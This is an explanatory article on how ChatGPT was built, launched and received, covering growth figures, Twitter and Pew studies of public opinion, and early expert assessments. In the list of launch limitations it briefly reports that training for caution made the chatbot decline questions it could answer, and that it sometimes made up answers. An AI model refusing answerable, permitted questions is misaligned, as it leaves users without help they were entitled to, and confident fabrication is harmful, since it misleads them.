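# How ChatGPT was received in late 2022, and what AI demonstrations tell us about progress and product readiness

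## What OpenAI released in November 2022 and why it spread

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that replies to typed messages in ordinary language, made by the San Francisco company OpenAI. OpenAI released it to the public on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview", its term for an unfinished early release meant to gather feedback. More than a million people signed up within five days. Within weeks, ChatGPT had become the best-known example of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code on request, and Google had reportedly declared an internal "code red" over the threat to its search business.

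The release was also a demonstration, and demonstrations of AI go back at least to 1954. Makers usually stage them by choosing the inputs, the setting or the footage, but ChatGPT was an open trial in which members of the public typed whatever they liked. Both kinds of demonstration show a system's capability, which is what it can do at least some of the time. Its reliability, which is how often it succeeds across the cases that come up in use, takes much longer to find out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this point to a room of investors in January 2023. Kahn (2023) reported in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that Altman called the technology "impressive but not robust" and said that people who had seen it a hundred times would see the weaknesses.

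### How a text predictor became a conversation partner

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its core is a neural network, which consists of many simple arithmetic units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In training, the network takes in a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. The training software then adjusts the connections slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After billions of repetitions, the network has learned in detail which words tend to follow others in different contexts. To write, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text, and predicts again.

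This one procedure produces many abilities, since translating, summarizing and answering questions are all ways of continuing a text. It also explains why language models make false statements, their best-known fault, because nothing in the procedure checks whether a likely continuation is true.

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion of these connections and was trained on a huge number of web pages, all of Wikipedia and two large collections of books. It was powerful but awkward to use, and Kahn describes OpenAI's difficulty in getting it to produce exactly what a user wanted. A model trained only to predict text may well respond to a question with more questions, because a page of questions usually continues that way. GPT-3.5 was an updated family of models that finished training in early 2022. Outside developers could use these models through an application programming interface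 (API), which lets one company's software send text to another's and get text back.

OpenAI turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT using reinforcement learning from human feedback, and described the steps in its launch post (OpenAI, 2022). First, human trainers wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the training examples for InstructGPT, an earlier model tuned to follow written instructions, and trained the new model to imitate the mixture. Next, the company took messages that the chatbot had written, generated several alternatives to each, and had trainers rank them by quality. It used the rankings to train a reward model, which estimates how highly a human would rate an answer. Finally, the chatbot produced answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot towards higher scores.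 OpenAI repeated this process several times.

The raters' preferences therefore shaped the product, sometimes in ways nobody had planned. Jan Leike, who then led the OpenAI team working on making models do what their users want, described the process in Heaven (2023), *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Raters were to favour answers that were helpful, truthful and not toxic, and the chatbot was meant to make clear that it was an AI system. Early users often saw the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", which no one had written in. It stuck because raters ranked answers containing it highly. Trainers also preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, which OpenAI said was partly why the chatbot was wordy.

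To illustrate the improvement, the launch post compared how InstructGPT and ChatGPT responded to a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT accepted the premise and described how excited Columbus was to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway. OpenAI picked the example, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT caught false premises, but it does illustrate the kind of behaviour the tuning aimed at.

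### The launch and what staff expected

According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a December 2021 project for a tool that searched the internet and wrote answers. The team began attaching a similar conversational interface to GPT-3.5. In an interview with Gergely (2023) in *Inside OpenAI*, OpenAI engineering manager Evan Morikawa said product work began in the summer of 2022, when a few engineers, designers and researchers, together with OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, took over a room and started trying out ideas.

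The early testers were lukewarm. Brockman told Kahn that they did not know what they were supposed to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI turned for a time to expert chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the right data to train them. Brockman told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by" ChatGPT (quoted in Willison 2025).

In mid-November OpenAI's executives changed course and ordered employees to release a chatbot in two weeks, according to a column by Kevin Roose of The New York Times that Tony (2023) reposted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*. Some employees were puzzled, because a much stronger model, GPT-4, was nearly ready for release in early 2023. But some executives feared that rivals would release a chatbot first, and they thought feedback on an old model would help improve the new one. Members of the team told The Verge that John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder,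 had the deciding vote, and that he and Altman pushed for an early release. OpenAI was also raising money at the time, which it called a coincidence.

The release consisted of a blog post, a thread of tweets from Altman and a web page with a text box. Anyone who made an account could use it for free without installing anything. Altman called it "an early demo of what's possible" and warned of "a lot of limitations".

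OpenAI listed those limitations in the launch post. The chatbot sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and the company gave three reasons why this was hard to fix:

- The reinforcement learning stage had no source of truth to score answers against.
- Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.
- Imitating human trainers misled it, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows and not on what the trainer knows.

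The chatbot could say it didn't know an answer, then answer correctly when the question was slightly reworded. It usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant when it should have asked. It was too wordy, and it would sometimes comply with harmful requests or show bias. OpenAI asked users to report problems and offered prizes of up to $500 in API credits for good reports. The post therefore described, from the first day, most of the faults that critics would focus on in the following months.

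Many OpenAI employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch, according to The Atlantic's account, excerpted in Willison (2023). Others ran a betting pool on how many people would use the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Staff later printed the phrase "low-key research preview" on laptop stickers. The Verge describes a Slack poll in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000, and colleagues told the one person who suggested a million that this was wildly optimistic. The accounts conflict on the top guess, unless they describe two separate polls. In both, the typical guess was too low by a factor of ten or more. Altman told the investors in January that he would have expected about a tenth of the hype.

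Some evidence supported the low guesses. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped months earlier, and Meta had just taken down another system, Galactica, after three days. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at Microsoft's Build conference earlier in 2022 to almost no reaction. About 50 friends and family members had tried the ChatGPT prototype, and Liam Fedus, an OpenAI researcher, recalled that only about 10 per cent of them used it every day. That is about five people, too few to predict much, though two of them, both company founders, reportedly kept it open for 12 to 16 hours a day.

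Staff had also worked with the technology for years. "We forget how surprising they can be for the outside world sometimes," Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven of the company's models. This familiarity also influenced the safety decision. Agarwal said the team did not see the chatbot as a completely new risk because GPT-3.5 was already available to developers. Schulman's main worry was that the model made things up. Limited tests before the launch suggested that it was a bit more factual than the models already available, and the team decided that this was enough.

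Others remembered being more confident. Schulman had expected the chatbot to gain a following, but not a mainstream one. Fedus knew that earlier attempts at a general-purpose chatbot had failed, but thought the private test had shown that people might enjoy this one. These interviews date from early 2023, when everyone involved knew the outcome, and they are hard to reconcile with Brockman's account that the project had failed to impress its own makers. The betting pool is better evidence because people made their guesses before the result was known.

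Fedus remembered the first evening of ChatGPT's release as quiet, and the team realized only the next day that it was becoming a big success. Users in Japan overwhelmed the servers while the researchers in San Francisco slept. For weeks, many visitors saw only a page with the message "ChatGPT is at capacity right now".

### The model that developers already had

The staff were also surprised because OpenAI had been offering much the same technology for most of the year. "The same basic models had been available on the API for almost a year", Leike told Heaven. Altman later put it at about ten months, which fits the release of InstructGPT in January 2022. Schulman added that the models' raw abilities did not differ substantially on standard tests. A commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American computing society, also judged ChatGPT not particularly more intelligent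 or powerful than earlier versions of GPT-3. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, told Chow (2023), in *How ChatGPT Managed to Grow Faster Than TikTok or Instagram*, that most people in the field were "pretty surprised" at ChatGPT's sudden popularity, given the lack of any fundamental breakthrough.

Altman recalled expecting a developer to build a good conversational product on the API. He said OpenAI kept telling its customers that people wanted to talk to these models, but nobody quite built such a product, so the company eventually did. Developers reply that OpenAI's own rules long prohibited most of the interesting uses of chatbots. If so, the ten months without such a product are weaker evidence that outsiders overlooked an obvious idea, because OpenAI had blocked some of the ways to build it.

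The chatbot also differed from the old model in more than its interface. Fedus said that OpenAI had added some conversational data and slightly changed the training process, and that the conversational data turned out to have "a big positive impact". Standard tests of the time would not have captured much of this, because they measured whether a model could get an answer right and hardly measured whether an ordinary person could get that answer out of it.

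### Why it spread

When asked what had driven the growth, Leike answered, "we don't understand. We don't know." Observers have proposed several causes, but OpenAI changed most of these factors at once, and nobody ran an experiment to separate their effects, such as offering some visitors a paid or narrower version. That leaves only comparison with earlier systems.

ChatGPT was free to use, while OpenAI charged developers who used its API for the text they processed. Free access must have helped ChatGPT spread. Altman put the computing cost at "single-digit cents" per conversation, and few casual users would have paid even that. But BlenderBot and Galactica had also been free, so price alone does not explain why ChatGPT spread. The $20 monthly subscription that OpenAI introduced in February 2023 doesn't show how much price mattered either, because the free version remained available.

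Chow stressed the simplicity of the page, a box to type in much like Google's, and the ease of adjusting a request when the first answer disappointed. Schulman also thought the dialogue format mattered, because users could get to what they wanted "by going back and forth". The API, by contrast, was hard for ordinary people to use. But BlenderBot and the system shown at Microsoft Build were also chatbots, so the format alone doesn't explain why ChatGPT spread. The Build audience mostly watched, and watching someone else's conversation seems to have impressed people much less than having their own.

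**Breadth of uses.** The team had considered a tool for meetings, for writing or for coding, but Schulman argued for keeping the focus wide. Kahn reports that in the first 24 hours, a software executive used ChatGPT to debug code, a food blogger asked it for a cookie recipe, an engineer asked for a *Seinfeld* script, a dermatologist asked medical questions, and many students gave it their homework. A coding assistant would have reached only the first of these people. But GPT-3 had been just as broad, and that had not made it famous. Breadth also had a drawback, since the early testers had not known what to say to a program that would talk about anything.

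ChatGPT spread partly because its results were easy to share. Schulman remembered days after the launch when the Twitter feed "was filling up with ChatGPT screenshots", which showed people both what the chatbot could do and what to type. Chow lists novelty first among the reasons it went viral, and cites a biblical verse, passed round by users, about removing a peanut butter sandwich from a VCR. The private test offers some evidence that other people's examples mattered. Its 50 users had a free conversational chatbot of equal breadth but hardly anyone else's examples to copy, and most did not take to it. However, the group was tiny, and friends of the staff are not a sample of the public. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) gives figures from the web analytics firm Similarweb for desktop visits in January 2023. Direct visits, in which people typed the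 address or opened a saved link, made up 64 per cent, and about 22 per cent came through links on other sites. These figures do not help much, because someone who saw a screenshot and then typed the address would count as a direct visitor.

BlenderBot and ChatGPT were both free and conversational, but BlenderBot failed. The quality of the conversation must account for part of the gap, and ChatGPT's developers point to the human ratings and the added dialogue data. The Columbus exchange is the sort of improvement they had in mind. But the extra tuning and the dialogue format arrived together, and the tuning was largely for dialogue, so this evidence can't separate their effects.

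Timing probably contributed too. Image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the openly available Stable Diffusion had got many people used to typing a request and receiving something surprising. Google and others had held back comparable chatbots for fear of the harm they might do, so ChatGPT had little competition.

Most of what amazed people about ChatGPT in December 2022 had been available through OpenAI's API since about January, and a good part of it since 2020. Underlying ability barely changed in the ten months before ChatGPT's release, while public attention went from almost nothing to enormous, so the attention came mainly from better access and usability rather than a jump in raw capability. A wave of public astonishment is therefore a poor guide to when a technical advance happened.

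### How many people used it

The launch became famous for reaching 100 million users in two months, a figure that analysts at the Swiss bank UBS, not OpenAI, estimated in a research note on 1 February 2023. Hu (2023) reported the note for Reuters the next day in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, and news outlets around the world repeated it. UBS started from Similarweb's estimate that about 13 million unique visitors a day used ChatGPT in January, more than double the December level. The version of the note that Wodecki saw put the monthly total at 123 million unique visitors, up 116 per cent in a month, which implies about 57 million for December. The analysts then treated unique visitors to the website as active users.

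Similarweb estimates a site's traffic without access to the site's own records. Willison (2023), in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, wrote that it uses information from some browser extensions, and considered Roose's figures more reliable. Two sources with knowledge of the figures told Roose that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day. Similarweb's 13 million daily visitors would have made at least 13 million visits, so the two sets of figures cannot both be right if they measure the same thing. Part of the gap may come from people who visited the site, saw the "at capacity" notice and left without using the chatbot.

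ChatGPT's growth record has a similar weakness. In UBS's comparison, TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram took two and a half years, but those figures came from Sensor Tower, a different firm that tracks mobile apps. Even by the insiders' lower count, ChatGPT grew very fast, since Instagram needed nearly a year to reach its first 10 million users. Whether ChatGPT grew faster than TikTok depends on the UBS estimate.

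Much confusion about ChatGPT's size comes from mixing units. The number of sign-ups includes everyone who has ever made an account, even those who tried the chatbot only once, so it can only rise. Monthly users are the different people who used it at least once in a month, and weekly users are those who used it at least once in a week. Every weekly user is also a monthly one, so 100 million a week is a stronger claim than 100 million a month. Even careful writers confuse the two. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, noted Altman announcing more than 800 million weekly users on 6 October 2025, and the following month the same blog gave the figure as 800 million monthly.

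| Date | Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early December 2022 | 1 million | Sign-ups in five days | OpenAI |
| January 2023 | 100 million | Monthly users | UBS estimate from web traffic |
| Early February 2023 | Over 30 million | Users, period not stated | Two insiders, in Roose |
| November 2023 | 100 million | Weekly users | Altman, in Gergely |
| December 2024 | 300 million | Weekly users | The Verge |
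| October 2025 | Over 800 million | Weekly users | Altman, in Willison |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Weekly users | OpenAI |

The last figure comes from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), which covers its developer conference on 29 September 2026. The recap refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which may include users of OpenAI's other products. CTV News reported earlier that year that OpenAI had passed one billion "active users", a term that doesn't specify a period. The audience grew twelvefold between November 2023 and September 2026, according to OpenAI's own weekly counts.

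## How public opinion formed and changed

About 1.6 million people wrote about ChatGPT on Twitter (now X) in the nine weeks after its release. Twitter posts are the largest record of the public's first reactions, but researchers have seen different trends in them. Some saw enthusiasm cool from January 2023, while others saw criticism fade through June. Pollsters, who survey representative samples of adults rather than only people who choose to post, found that worry about AI rose sharply during 2023 and has persisted since.

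### What Twitter users wrote

*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analyses 3.8 million tweets that mentioned ChatGPT by name, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries between 30 November 2022 and 1 February 2023. It examines who tweeted about ChatGPT, when they joined the discussion and what position they took.

The researchers used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to label each tweet as favourable, neutral or unfavourable towards ChatGPT and its impact. One of them then classified a fresh random sample of 500 tweets by hand, and the model's labels matched in 87 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches expected by chance, was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model did almost as well on negative tweets as on positive ones, so there was little sign that it favoured its maker's product. When three people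 independently labelled an earlier batch of 500 tweets, they reached only moderate agreement, so some of the mismatches probably come from tweets that people read differently.

By this count, 51.0 per cent of the tweets were neutral, 30.6 per cent favourable and 18.4 per cent unfavourable. Activity dipped in mid-December and picked up in January with news of Microsoft's investment and a paid version. Criticism tended to cluster around particular events. On 10 December, for instance, a widely shared tweet described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and an image generator, and many writers, editors and art directors objected, citing ethics and the devaluing of creative work.

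Rauchfleisch and colleagues treat the launch as a "focusing event", one that concentrates public attention on an issue, and describe it as "a carefully staged, high-visibility occasion" with coordinated announcements. This description fits poorly with staff accounts, in which OpenAI published a blog post, Altman posted a few tweets and many employees did not notice the launch. OpenAI did make the chatbot easy to try, but the staff who bet on at most 100,000 users were not expecting a spectacle. The paper's statistics do not depend on the description, because unplanned events can focus attention too.

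### Who joined, and when

The researchers expected people to judge ChatGPT by what it might do to their own work. To test this, they had GPT-4o mini infer each user's occupation from the profile text, then looked it up in O*NET, a US government database that scores jobs by the level of writing, programming and mathematics they require. They could do this for about 31 per cent of users. Computer programmers wrote the most tweets in this group (14.3 per cent), followed by general and operations managers (11.2 per cent) and graphic designers (8.7 per cent).

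About a fifth of the users had joined the conversation about ChatGPT by the twelfth day. Statisticians, information security analysts, programmers and web developers were among the first, and technical writers, authors and editors generally joined later.

People in writing-heavy jobs were also less enthusiastic. Each extra point on O*NET's writing scale lowered the odds that a tweet was favourable rather than neutral by about 10 per cent. Occupations in the sample typically differed by about 0.6 of a point, so the usual difference in odds was nearer 6 per cent. People in writing-heavy jobs were no more likely than others to post unfavourable tweets.

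The paper's abstract describes people in technical jobs as both earlier and more positive, but the detailed results link these traits to different skills. Programming skill was associated with joining early but had no detectable link to opinion among people with the same writing and mathematics scores. Mathematics skill was associated with favourable tweets but had no clear link to timing in the main model.

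The researchers also compared countries, using the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede's scores for national culture. Users in countries that score high on individualism, such as the Netherlands and the UK, joined earlier and were more critical. A typical difference in individualism between users raised the odds of an unfavourable tweet by about 14 per cent. Users in countries with a low tolerance for uncertainty were less likely to be favourable, but they did not join noticeably later. Acceptance of unequal power, the third trait tested, had no measurable link to users' attitudes or to when they joined.

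### How an average can fall when nobody changes their mind

Rauchfleisch and colleagues argue that the conversation grew more critical because sceptics joined it, and that the early enthusiasts did not change their views. This is a composition effect, a shift in average opinion caused by a change in who is speaking.

Suppose that 100 programmers post about ChatGPT in the first week, and 60 of them are favourable. In the eighth week the same 100 programmers are still posting and hold the same views, but 100 writers have joined them, 20 of whom are favourable. The favourable share has dropped from 60 per cent to 40 per cent (80 of 200), although nobody has changed their mind. The weekly averages would be the same if no writers had joined and 20 of the 60 favourable programmers had turned against the chatbot.

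Researchers can tell the two apart only by following the same people over time, and Rauchfleisch and colleagues did not report such a test. They instead compared different people, giving each user an average score between −1 (always unfavourable) and +1 (always favourable). Users who joined later scored lower, by about 0.001 for each day. Over the 63 days of the study, this adds up to a drop of roughly 0.06, the same as if six users in every hundred had been neutral instead of favourable.

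The study directly tests whether later joiners were less positive, but it only infers that earlier joiners' views didn't change. That inference has several weak points. If bad news in January made everyone more critical, people who first posted in January would score lower than people who had posted mostly in December, even if the two groups had the same outlook. An early enthusiast who lost faith and stopped posting would look like a change in who was posting, even though that person had changed their mind. And the average user wrote only 2.4 tweets, so for many people there are no earlier and later views to compare.

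The changing mix of users probably explains part of the cooling in opinion, but the evidence does not support the paper's claim that it explains most of it. Later joiners were less positive even when they had the same skill scores and came from similar countries, so an influx of writers cannot be the whole reason. Critical users from individualistic countries joined early, so the later arrival of users from less individualistic countries such as Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria should by itself have made the conversation more positive. The paper also acknowledges that its data cannot establish causes.

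### Why other Twitter studies found different trends

The trend in public opinion was small, and not every study found it. Haque, Dharmadasa and colleagues (2022) studied the early excitement in *I think this is the most disruptive technology*. They gathered 10,732 English tweets from 5 to 7 December 2022, used software to sort them into nine topics, and labelled 100 from each topic by hand. The share of positive tweets was 92 per cent for entertainment, 81 per cent for software development, 52 per cent for education and 38 per cent for tweets in which people tested ChatGPT with questions. These testers were the least impressed, and some complained that ChatGPT sounded confident when it was wrong.

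Leiter, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT*, tracked tweets with the hashtag #ChatGPT up to 9 February 2023. On a scale from 0 (negative) to 2 (positive), average sentiment fell from a peak of about 1.15 to about 1.10, with the decline starting in January. The share of positive tweets fell and the share of neutral tweets rose, while the share of negative tweets held steady. Koonchanok, Pan and Jang (2023), in *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter*, tracked the same hashtag until 10 June 2023 and found that the share of negative tweets fell from 21.75 per cent in December to 13.94 per cent in June.

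| Study | Period | Tweets | Positive / neutral / negative (%) | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haque and colleagues | 5–7 December 2022 | 10,732 | 38 to 92 positive, by topic | Too short to show one |
| Rauchfleisch and colleagues | 30 November 2022 – 1 February 2023 | 3.8 million | 30.6 / 51.0 / 18.4 | Later joiners slightly less positive |
| Leiter and colleagues | 30 November 2022 – 9 February 2023 | 334,808 | 29.9 / 52.2 / 17.9 | Slight cooling from January |
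| Koonchanok and colleagues | 5 December 2022 – 10 June 2023 | 314,645 | 35.3 / 45.8 / 18.9 | Fewer negative tweets by June |

The last two studies probably disagree largely because they cover periods of different lengths. Both used the same hashtag and the same sentiment classifier, a program trained on 198 million tweets, but one stopped in February and the other in June. Negative tweets could have held steady over the winter and declined in the spring. Changes in who was posting could even have made later tweets less negative, because people who tried ChatGPT once and disliked it had little reason to keep posting, but no one has tested this.

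Measured sentiment also depends on the language of the tweets. Leiter and colleagues found that English tweets were the most favourable, and that sentiment drifted down in English, French and German but started low and rose in Japanese and Spanish. Japanese tweets made up 12.7 per cent of the sample that Rauchfleisch and colleagues studied but only 6.4 per cent of Leiter's, so the two studies' averages combine opposing trends in different proportions.

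The studies also measured different things. Leiter's and Koonchanok's teams measured sentiment, the emotional tone of a tweet, whereas Rauchfleisch and colleagues measured stance, the writer's attitude to ChatGPT. A tweet calling the chatbot frighteningly good is fearful in tone but favourable in stance. Leiter's team read 18 tweets that their software had correctly tagged as fearful, and half expressed alarm at how capable ChatGPT was. The studies also defined "neutral" differently. Haque's team reserved it for mixed or ambiguous tweets, while GPT-4o mini was instructed to apply it to every tweet without a clear preference. This must account for part of the gap between Haque's high positive shares and the 30.6 per cent in the larger study.

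Automated labels were often wrong, too. Leiter's team checked 40 by hand and found nine mistakes, mostly neutral tweets that the software had marked as positive or negative. Koonchanok's team found that the classifier gave too many positive labels and too few negative ones. They also removed almost a third of their tweets as duplicates, adverts or the work of likely bots, whereas Leiter's team removed only retweets and 15 suspected bot accounts. With errors this large, the slight cooling that Leiter's team measured could easily be noise. The fall of almost eight percentage points in negative tweets is harder to dismiss, though a steady bias in the classifier would affect the measured share of negative tweets.

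### What polls found

Studies of tweets leave out people who did not post about ChatGPT. Surveys by the Pew Research Center can include them, because Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, which gives nearly every US adult a chance of selection. *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) reports Pew's March 2023 survey of 10,701 US adults. Although ChatGPT had been famous for months, 42 per cent had heard nothing about it, and only 14 per cent had used it.

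About eight in ten people with a postgraduate degree had heard of ChatGPT, compared with 41 per cent of those with a high school education or less. Opinions among people who had tried it were more measured than those in the early tweets. Thirty-five per cent called it extremely or very useful, 39 per cent somewhat useful, and 27 per cent not very or not at all useful.

Pew also regularly asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). Interviewers swap the order of the first two answers to avoid favouring either. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, 38 per cent were more concerned than excited. By early August 2023 the figure had risen to 52 per cent, according to Pew's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence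 in daily life*.

A composition effect like the one on Twitter cannot explain that jump, because Pew chose the people it asked and weighted the answers to match the adult population each time. Many Americans must have changed their minds or formed a view for the first time. The effect could still appear within subgroups. Among people who had heard a lot about AI, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 to 47 per cent, but the group itself grew from about 26 to 33 per cent of adults. If the original members had kept their views and every newcomer had been more concerned than excited, that share would have reached only about 46 per cent. Newcomers would not have been that unanimous, so some of the people who had already heard a lot about AI must have become more worried.

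The Pew and Twitter findings are compatible, since Pew asked about AI in daily life, a much broader subject than one chatbot, and its surveys cover a longer period. But the Pew findings limit how far the Twitter result generalizes. A good part of the American public changed its view of AI in the eight months after ChatGPT's release, even if nobody on Twitter changed their mind about the chatbot in the first nine weeks.

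### How the news changed

Most of the Americans who had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023 had never used it, so they relied on other people's accounts, including the news. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared 5,846 articles about AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before the launch and the six months after it. The number of articles rose from an average of 132 a month to 842, a little over sixfold. (The paper's abstract says tenfold, which its own counts do not support.)

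The researchers used software that tags each sentence with the kind of situation it describes, such as a warning or a risk. After ChatGPT's launch, the share of articles with at least one danger-related tag rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, and warnings became about three times as common relative to other kinds of sentence. Two researchers then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from before the launch and half from after. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences. In the later ones the figure was about two thirds, and in the rest AI was either neutral or a protection against the danger. Fraud and abuse with AI tools accounted for much of the increase, and mentions of unspecified threats roughly doubled.

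The team did not try to show that ChatGPT caused these changes. They found the articles with Google's search engine, which may favour recent ones and so exaggerate the growth in coverage. Any such bias would have less effect on the comparison of what the articles said.

*Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (Karanouh, 2023) found more positive coverage in 7,989 headlines published between late November 2022 and late March 2023. About 81 per cent were positive or neutral, and positive headlines outnumbered negative ones. Many concerned business, with "google", "microsoft" and "stock" among the most frequent words, while "job" appeared only 172 times. A headline about a product launch can sound positive even when the article quotes a warning. Karanouh's collection also stopped two months before Ryazanov's. She scored the headlines with VADER, which relies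 on a list of emotionally charged words. When Koonchanok's team tested three such tools on tweets, VADER did worst, scoring 51 on a measure where random guessing scored 33. Ryazanov's hand-checked sentences are stronger evidence of how the press treated risk.

The increase in danger language overlaps with the jump in public concern, and heavy coverage of AI's risks probably contributed to that concern. But journalists may have been responding to their readers' worries, and both groups may have been reacting to the same events. These studies cannot separate the explanations.

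### More use, and no less concern

ChatGPT was a novelty in 2023, but by February 2026, 44 per cent of American adults used it, according to a survey of 5,119 adults in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Concern about AI, measured in separate Pew surveys, barely changed over the same period. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the figures up to June 2026.

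| Year | Use or have used ChatGPT (%) | More concerned than excited about AI (%) | More excited than concerned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 37 | 18 |
| 2022 | – | 38 | 15 |
| 2023 | 18 | 52 | 10 |
| 2024 | 23 | 51 | 11 |
| 2025 | 34 | 50 | 10 |
| 2026 | 44 | 52 | 9 |

The figures in the first column are not fully comparable, because Pew changed its questions. Until 2025 it asked people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had ever used it. In 2026 it asked about ChatGPT along with other chatbots, and reported how many people "ever use" it. The change could lower the 2026 figure, since a person who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 might answer yes to the old question and no to the new one. It could also raise the figure, since a list of brand names might remind people of a chatbot they had forgotten. The 14 per cent from March 2023 does not belong in the series, because Pew worked it out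 from questions about using ChatGPT for work, learning or entertainment. Even so, the growth is too large for wording alone to explain. In early 2025, a fifth of US adults still said they had heard nothing about ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT*.

Almost all of the rise in concern came before most people had used ChatGPT, and the overall level has stayed steady as use has spread. The trend differs by age, however. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42 to 55 per cent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 per cent among those aged 50 to 64. Young adults also use chatbots the most, so familiarity has not reassured them, but the surveys do not show whether chatbot use or something else made them more worried.

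Job losses are one of the main fears of adults under 30. In June 2026, 73 per cent of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the US over the next 20 years, up from 61 per cent two years earlier. Among all adults, the figure rose from 64 to 71 per cent.

People can find a chatbot useful and still worry about AI as a whole. In the February 2026 survey, 30 per cent of adults said that chatbots helped their productivity and 5 per cent said that they hurt it. But 40 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16 per cent expected a positive one. People were less pessimistic about their own future, with 31 per cent expecting harm and 23 per cent a benefit.

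Most Americans also think AI is advancing too quickly. Gottfried and colleagues found that 63 per cent held this view, 19 per cent thought the pace was about right, 2 per cent thought it too slow and 16 per cent were not sure. Sixty-seven per cent had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024, and about six in ten were not confident that US companies would develop and use it responsibly.

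## What experts said and how their verdicts have held up

Specialists judged ChatGPT within weeks of its release, and many were less impressed than the people sharing screenshots of it. Their verdicts are remembered mostly as one-line dismissals or alarms, but each expert made several separate claims about how new the technology was, what it was good for, how often it failed and what the method could ever achieve. Some of these claims have held up much better than others.

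### The verdicts of the first months

OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, gave one of the earliest warnings. On 10 December 2022, ten days after the launch, he tweeted that ChatGPT was "good enough at some things to create a misleading impression of greatness", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO admits ChatGPT risks*. He called it a mistake to rely on the chatbot for anything important. He said it was great for creative inspiration, but relying on it for factual queries was "not such a good idea".

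AI professionals found the same mix of successes and failures. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes ChatGPT writing a program to fetch the weather at the user's location. But the chatbot could not multiply algebraic expressions, and it gave up on a puzzle about how the three members of a family were related.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, told a small online gathering in January 2023 that "in terms of underlying techniques, ChatGPT is not particularly innovative," according to ZDNet's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*. Google had invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, in 2017, and the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio had built a small neural language model about 20 years earlier.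 LeCun credited Google's DeepMind laboratory with the method of training on human rankings, and said that half a dozen start-ups had very similar technology. He praised ChatGPT as good engineering, and likened it to the self-driving car with which Sebastian Thrun won a US military competition in 2005.

LeCun was answering a journalist who had asked whether the public would ever associate Meta with breakthroughs as it did OpenAI. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative,'* thought ZDNet's headline read like "sour grapes" but found the story itself less provocative. LeCun also wrote, in a tweet quoted by Digital Trends, that language models were fine as writing assistants but not as search engines or for answering questions, because human feedback reduced the most frequent mistakes without fixing the cause. Later in 2023, in the TIME interview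 *Yann LeCun*, he called language models "an off-ramp" on the highway to intelligent machines and said that bigger models and more data would not lead to human intelligence.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, called ChatGPT the greatest bullshitter ever in *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2022). They used the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech meant to persuade without regard for the truth. Narayanan told Angwin (2023), in *Decoding the hype about AI*, that they did not mean the word as a moral judgement. They argued that training rewards plausible text, so a reader who doesn't already know the answer cannot tell a good reply from a bad one. When they asked ChatGPT some basic questions about information security, most of the answers sounded right but were wrong. They also suspected that errors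 would become harder to spot as models improved, because the models were becoming more convincing as fast as they were becoming more accurate.

But the same essay argued that ChatGPT could be extremely useful for three kinds of task:

- tasks where the user can easily check the answer, such as debugging a program
- tasks where truth doesn't matter, such as writing fiction
- tasks where the training data contains a source of truth, such as translation, because the web holds many pages in more than one language.

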